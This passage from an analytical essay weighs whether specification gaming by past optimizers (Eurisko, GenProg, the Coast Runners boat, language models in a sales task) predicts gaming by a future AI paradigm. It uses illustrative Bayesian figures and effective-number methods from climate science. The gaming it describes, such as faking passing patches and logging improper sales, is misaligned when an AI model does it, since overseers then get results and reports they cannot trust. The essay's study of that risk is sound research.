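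These successes support the view that a well-chosen finding can generalize further than sceptics expect. Findings about bacteria can apply to humans because all known life has a common ancestry, so the two share biological machinery. They don't share everything, and an alien who had studied only bacteria might wrongly conclude that the intelligent creatures on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. Adversarial examples have persisted through changes within deep learning, which is weaker evidence about a change away from it. Optimizers have no common ancestor, so if gaming carries over to a new kind of optimizer, it will be because both the old and new kinds maximize flawed scores.

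Ruthenis (2023) argues instead, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, that today's AI and a future AGI may share little except the name "AI". Studying the hand-written opponents in old shooting games wouldn't show how a language model works inside, and Ruthenis thinks language models may be an equally poor guide to a machine with human-like general ability. Ruthenis puts the burden of proof on those who disagree.

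The essay is mainly a criticism of reassuring conclusions. Ruthenis accepts that language models of the time were not secretly plotting, but worries that researchers will remember "AI is safe", make a small change to the design, and fail to notice that the change removed what made the models safe.

This argument is a good one about how systems think, but gaming depends much less on that. Eurisko and a chatbot have almost nothing in common internally, yet both exploited a score. Predicting H59's misbehaviour would have required knowing about its access to the credit records and very little about Lenat's heuristics. Ruthenis's burden of proof still applies to the rate of gaming, which varied widely even among language models.

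A reviewer of the essay thinks it overstates the case, and says researchers should learn from present systems through theory and not through surface resemblance or by extending trends. The reviewer also lists what a catastrophic failure would need:

- a goal too complex to specify easily;
- decisions that developers can't simulate well in advance and that allow catastrophic mistakes;
- enough ability to make such a mistake.

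An emptied list or a boat going in circles meets neither of the last two conditions. This is another reason the recorded cases are weak evidence of how much damage a successor's gaming would do, which matters for the strong form.

Byrnes agrees that language models are a poor guide, because they acquire most of their ability by learning to predict human writing and so turn the human behavior they observe directly into their own. In his example, which uses numbers he says are partly made up, a model might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem before training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, and 30% after all later training. On a logarithmic scale, imitation accounts for about 95% of that improvement. Models also pick up human habits and common sense through imitation, which is why a chatbot asked to help make paperclips gives ordinary, sensible help.

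A brain-like system would have no such stage. Its desires would grow out of the reward function as coded, even where that differs from what the programmers meant. Byrnes therefore expects failures caused by AI pursuing its coded objective too literally to become a serious problem again. Many researchers worried about such failures in the 2010s, but the idea later became something of a joke.

If he is right, the older evidence is more relevant to a successor than the newer evidence. The Coast Runners boat learned from a coded reward with no human text to imitate, as his future system would. He also names a mechanism and says where it would operate, so his argument doesn't depend on counting cases.

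The argument depends on the successor not learning from people. Developers may not want to write a reward by hand, since they have language models that could judge behaviour and a great deal of text. Byrnes considers a reward learned from human judgments and rejects it. Reinforcement learning only nudges a language model that is already capable, he argues, but it would have to build a brain-like system's whole behaviour, and optimization that strong would find the errors in the learned reward. Gao and colleagues' results support the claim that strong optimization finds such errors. It is less certain whether the result would be a dangerous agent, as Byrnes expects, or a useless one, since a language model pushed too hard against its reward tends to produce gibberish.

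Many experiments on language models look only at behaviour, so researchers could avoid most of these disputes by repeating those experiments on a new kind of system. For example, they could place the system in the same exploitable environments and count how often it cheats. This would be the most reliable evidence, but nobody can collect it until there is a system to test.

Some tests may also be less informative when researchers reuse them on other kinds of system. A questionnaire that identifies language models prone to flattery might predict nothing about a system that generalizes differently from its training. Counting instances of gaming is more reliable because it measures the behaviour directly, although a system that behaves well in one test environment could still behave badly elsewhere.

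### Would a more capable system know what people meant?

A transformative AI would presumably understand what a sorting routine is for, which GenProg did not, so it could recognise that nobody wanted an empty list and might avoid that solution. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from simple optimizers, because none of them could use an understanding of the task to behave better.

The usual reply is that understanding what someone wants is different from wanting it too. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees Ahmed join a queue and come away with ice cream learns what Ahmed wanted and how to get ice cream, but has a reason to queue only if they already like ice cream. Similarly, hunters may understand an animal's intentions very well and use that understanding to kill it. On this view, a system that worked out its designers' intentions would have learned another fact about the world,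 and what it did with that fact would depend on its reward.

Some evidence for the reply comes from systems that do understand instructions. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' sales task, some language models logged improper sales when they weren't told not to. With that instruction, the models almost entirely stopped, so they could evidently tell which sales were improper. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the models may also have inferred from the instruction how much the user cared.

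If Byrnes is right, the objection is stronger for some successors than for others. Most people care about what others want, and he attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. Language models pick up something similar by imitating people. A system that learned only from a coded score would have neither source of concern for what people want, however well it understood its designers.

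Designers could respond by rewarding the system for doing what it believes they want. But they would need to score whether its beliefs were right and whether it was acting on them, and that score could also have gaps. If they did this to prevent gaming, it would be a specific countermeasure, which the forecast excludes. They might instead do it because plain-language requests are convenient, as they are with chatbots. If gaming were then rare, that would be evidence against the strong form of the forecast.

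## How much should the recurrence raise confidence in the forecast?

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising the probabilities of rival explanations given new evidence. We multiply each explanation's probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

The competing explanations are general (G), shared-habits (S) and network-specific (D). The evidence is that a family "shows gaming", meaning researchers know of at least one sound case in it. The forecast is the weak one, that a successor would game an objective at least once during development.

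| Input | G | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before any evidence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a family with neural networks shows gaming | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that a family without them shows gaming | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the forecast is true | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

These inputs are illustrative judgments with no survey or measurement behind them, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. The useful result is how much the answer changes when an input changes.

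The 0.2 for families without networks reflects the modest version of the network-specific explanation, in which such gaming is rare but possible. If it were 0, a single sound case would rule the explanation out. The 0.7 under shared habits reflects doubt about whether the habits would outlast a change of paradigm. It corresponds to about a 71% chance that they last, given the earlier invented figures (90% if they last, 20% if they don't).

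### One family at a time

Before any evidence, the probability of the forecast is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56.

For deep reinforcement learning, which comes first, multiplying each starting probability by the chance of gaming in a neural family gives 0.285 for G, 0.27 for S and 0.36 for D. Dividing each by their sum, 0.915, gives the second row of the table below. The other rows follow in the same way.

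| Evidence so far | G | S | D | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| + language models | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| + evolution | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| + program repair without neural networks | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.79 |

Specification gaming in language models raises the forecast only from 0.566 to 0.571. Gaming in a second neural family was likely under all three explanations (0.95, 0.9 and 0.9), so seeing it barely changes their relative probabilities. Even this small increase is too large, because the calculation treats the two neural families as independent, although developers train most language models partly by reinforcement learning.

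Evolution is different because it had only a 0.2 chance of showing gaming under D. Its likelihood ratio of G to D is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, compared with 1.06 for a neural family. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final figure. If we leave out both neural families, the forecast still reaches 0.79. On these inputs, nearly all the support comes from systems that contain no neural network, although most current research on gaming is about systems that do.

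Further cases of the same kind soon add little to the forecast. Counting Eurisko's credit-stealing rule as a third family without networks would raise it only to 0.81. By then D's probability is almost zero, so new cases can only shift probability between G and S, which make nearly the same predictions. If G and S both gave every family a 0.9 chance of showing gaming, no number of cases could raise the forecast above 0.80.

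The starting probabilities matter less than one might expect. Someone who gives D a probability of 0.8 and splits the rest evenly starts with the forecast at 0.32 and ends at 0.72. Someone who gives D only 0.1 starts at 0.74 and ends at 0.81. The evidence narrows the gap from 42 percentage points to 9, provided the two agree on the other inputs, which they may well not do.

### Which inputs matter most?

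The calculation assumes that the two non-neural families are independent, and they probably aren't. GenProg is an evolutionary program. Other repair tools, such as RSRepair, make random changes without evolving anything, but researchers tested them on the same defects. So someone who believes D and already knows that evolved creatures game their scores would not be very surprised to see program repair do it too. If the probability under D of seeing gaming in the second non-neural family is 0.7 once the first is known, the forecast ends at 0.75, and the second family adds about 2 points instead of 6.

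A change in how people write objectives would weaken the forecast more. Suppose the builders of a successor will certainly write objectives differently, so that the forecast has only a 0.2 chance under S. The recurrence then raises the forecast's probability from 0.41 to 0.58, which is only slightly better than even odds. The gain is limited because the recurrence raises the probability of S as well as G, and the forecast is now unlikely under S.

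The most serious weakness is the 0.2 chance of gaming without neural networks under D. That figure might suit a single experiment, but researchers have run a great many, and a strange result only has to happen once to get reported. If one objective in a thousand is gamed without a neural network, the chance of at least one case is 20% after about 220 objectives and 80% after about 1,600. Replacing 0.2 with 0.8 for both non-neural families gives a forecast of 0.62, only 6 points above the starting value. Anecdotes are therefore weak evidence unless we know roughly how many attempts produced them.

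One reasonable reply is that program repair is better documented than a collection of anecdotes, since Qi and colleagues counted wrong patches for about half of GenProg's 105 defects. If we use 0.8 for evolution and keep 0.2 for program repair, the forecast ends at 0.75.

The other reply is that if a rate of one in a thousand is enough to produce stories in a large field, it may also be enough to produce a case in a large project. At that rate, the earlier example of 500 objectives gave a 39% chance of at least one case, so the forecast's probability under D should be about 0.39 instead of 0.2. The recurrence then raises the forecast's overall probability only from 0.64 to 0.68. The weak form is quite likely on these numbers, but mainly because of the size of the project.

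Together, these changes can remove almost all of the recurrence's effect on the forecast. If stories would surface anyway (0.8 under D) and people's habits in writing objectives will not last (0.2 under S), the forecast rises only from 0.41 to 0.46.

### When forty cases count as three

Each family entered the calculation once, however many cases it contains. A long list of examples may look as if it deserves more, and statisticians have a formula for how much more. If n sources have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the effective number of independent sources is

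n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

The average of n independent estimates, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, the variance is instead v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number of estimates is the number of independent estimates whose average would have that same variance.

For cases of gaming, ρ represents how far something that might make one case misleading, such as a shared test or a copied trick, would also mislead in another. With a correlation of 0.3, 40 cases count as 40/12.7, or about 3 independent cases. Ten cases count as 2.7, so the other 30 add less than half a case in total. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here.

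*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that when sources are positively dependent, the value of each additional source can fall very quickly, and even an unlimited number may be worth much less to a decision-maker than perfect information.

Nobody has measured ρ for gaming cases, so 0.3 is another illustrative number. Researchers have measured it for language models acting as judges, whose verdicts can be checked against known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while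 the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

Other panels give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206 count as 3.51 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling e-commerce data, used 21 judge configurations that count as about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between its judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family gave more independent evidence than adding a new prompt for a family already on the panel.

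Based on these figures, 0.3 seems reasonable for cases that all involve language models. It is probably too high for comparing Lenat's program with a chatbot, because the two share neither a test nor training text.

The formula above also assumes that every pair of cases is equally correlated. That assumption fails when biologists take many cells from each of a few animals, so *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper on heart muscle cells, applies the correction within each animal. With 20 cells from each of 10 animals and a correlation of 0.5 between cells from the same animal, the 200 cells count as 200/10.5, or about 19, independent cells.

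Suppose there are 10 gaming cases in each of four families, with a correlation of 0.3 within families and none between them. The 40 cases then count as 40/3.7 = 10.8 independent cases. Doubling the cases in each family would raise this only to 11.9, while doubling the number of families would raise it to 21.6. If families share sources of error, so that the correlation between them is also 0.3, the 40 cases count as only about 3. Listing more cases cannot show whether they do.

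In the Bayesian calculation, forty further independent non-neural cases would raise the forecast from 0.79 to 0.88. If the forty cases have an effective number of about 3, the forecast rises only to 0.82. Using the effective number here is a rough shortcut, since its formula comes from averaging measurements and not from weighing explanations. About 2 percentage points of either gain come from removing D's small remaining probability. The rest depends on the guess that G makes gaming slightly more likely than S does (0.95 against 0.9).

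### How climate scientists count their models

Climate science has the most developed version of this problem. Research centres build climate models and contribute the results to a shared archive, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The models agree that continued emissions will cause substantial warming. But *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) points out that the research groups share literature, data for checking their models, ideas for representing physical processes, and sometimes code. The models' agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

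Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models an ensemble of 24 was worth. They compared each model's simulation of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations and mapped its errors for 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature. The maps strongly resembled each other, so the researchers removed from each one the part that matched the average error of all the models, then measured the remaining similarity in two ways.

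One method calculates the eigenvalues of a table of correlations between every pair of models. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation lies along one separate pattern. The effective number is (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²), where λ is an eigenvalue. For three models, two of them identical and the third unrelated to them, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0, so the effective number is 9/5 = 1.8. Three unrelated models would have eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, which gives 3.

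The other method takes pairs of distant places on the map and measures how the models' errors in one place correlate with their errors in the other. Chance alone produces some correlation, and more of it when there are fewer independent models. After a standard transformation, the variance of these correlations should be 1/(M − 3) for M independent models. A variance of 1/6 would therefore indicate about nine independent models, however many are in the archive.

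The 24 models were equivalent to about 7.5 independent models by the eigenvalue method and about 9 by the other. Including the error common to all the models reduced the eigenvalue estimate to between 3 and 4. Estimates for single quantities ranged from about 3 to 15, and were lowest for smooth, large-scale quantities. A 25th model would have added only 1% to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

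Shared origins explained less of the similarity among the models than one might expect. When Pennell and Reichler removed six models that closely resembled another from the same centre or with shared code, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%, and the remaining models still had a good deal in common. Removing duplicate anecdotes from a list of gaming cases might likewise leave most of the dependence among the cases, if it comes from habits shared across the field.

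The answer also depends heavily on the formula. If every pair of sources has the same correlation ρ, the eigenvalue method gives n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ²). Because the correlation is squared, forty cases with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 9 instead of 3. The formula that gives 3 measures the precision of an average, while the eigenvalue method measures the number of distinct patterns, and neither is obviously the right one for a list of anecdotes.

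Counting families of related models can change the result as well as the confidence in it. *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) grouped models from a later CMIP archive by how similar their simulated temperatures and air pressures were. The 218 simulations came from 37 separately named models, which fell into 19 families. Correcting for the uneven representation of these families lowered the median estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, by 0.43 °C. The cut-off for belonging to a family was partly subjective, so the researchers checked their groupings against published descriptions of the models.

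### The error that every source shares

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, doubt that an effective number of models means much. If an ensemble contained eight independent models, each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all eight fell on the same side of the truth would be 1 in 128. The ensemble's full range of climate sensitivity, from 2.1 to 4.4 °C, would then contain the true value with about 99% confidence. They find that level of confidence unrealistic because all climate models share some limitations, which could push them all in the same direction.

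The same objection applies to gaming. An effective number of 3 or 9 measures how much the cases differ from one another, but it can't identify a feature they all share, such as objectives written by people with similar habits. If that feature causes the gaming and a successor lacks it, even a thousand effectively independent cases would mislead us about the successor.

Annan and Hargreaves recommend going back to conditional independence, the condition for multiplying likelihood ratios. They illustrate it with MIROC and MRI, two climate models from neighbouring Japanese institutes. Suppose a researcher must guess which of several unlabelled model outputs came from MIROC. If seeing the MRI output would change the guess, the two models are dependent for that researcher. They may not be dependent for someone else, since a person who knew nothing about the models' history would have no reason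 to change the guess.

The change from 0.2 to 0.7 for program repair is a judgment of this kind. It is how far someone who believes D would revise a prediction about GenProg after hearing about evolved creatures. It is easier to argue about than a single ρ for the whole list, because a critic can say which shared source should raise or lower it.

Conditioning on the hypothesis also avoids the opposite mistake of treating every resemblance as dependence. Abramowitz and colleagues note that good climate models ought to resemble each other wherever observations have settled how the climate works. Counting that resemblance as dependence would penalise models for being right. Similarly, if G is true, cases of gaming will look alike because they have the same real cause. That resemblance is the evidence for G, and discounting it as repetition would assume from the start that the argument from recurrence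 fails.

### What the calculation leaves out

We divided all the probability among the three explanations, which left no room for one that nobody has thought of. We can add a fourth, U, to stand for that possibility, but its inputs are harder to justify than those of the other three because we don't know what U claims.

Suppose U, the unknown explanation, starts at a probability of 0.2, the other three shrink in proportion, and U gives every family a 0.9 chance of showing gaming, as S does. U then rises from 0.20 to 0.27 because, like the others, it gains probability as D loses it. The forecast's probability ends at 0.72 if the forecast has an even chance of being true under U, 0.58 if it is certainly false under U, and 0.85 if it is certainly true. An unknown explanation could easily matter more to the forecast than another dozen cases.

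One possible explanation is that gaming depends on being able to try a very large number of solutions with few resources, as evolution and reinforcement learning both do in simulation. A successor to deep learning that learned from a handful of resource-intensive trials might then rarely find a loophole. Researchers can test an explanation like this by applying it to particular cases and looking for one that would count against it.

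The calculation also leaves out the strong form of the forecast, that gaming will be frequent. It counts a family as showing gaming whether one program in it has cheated or ten thousand have, so it can't distinguish frequent gaming from rare gaming. That would require counts of attempts as well as exploits.

Counts of specification gaming can be strong evidence. GenProg produced wrong patches that passed sound test scripts for 16 of the 105 defects it was tested on. If the defects were independent, that result would be about 140 million times more likely under the hypothesis that systems without neural networks game 20% of their objectives than under the hypothesis that they game 2%.

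But the defects came from a limited set of programs, and defects in the same program shared the same tests. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the 105 defects count as about 3 independent ones, and the same rough shortcut reduces the ratio from 140 million to about 1.8. Even a careful count from one area is therefore weak evidence about the rate in a system built another way and scored on other tasks.
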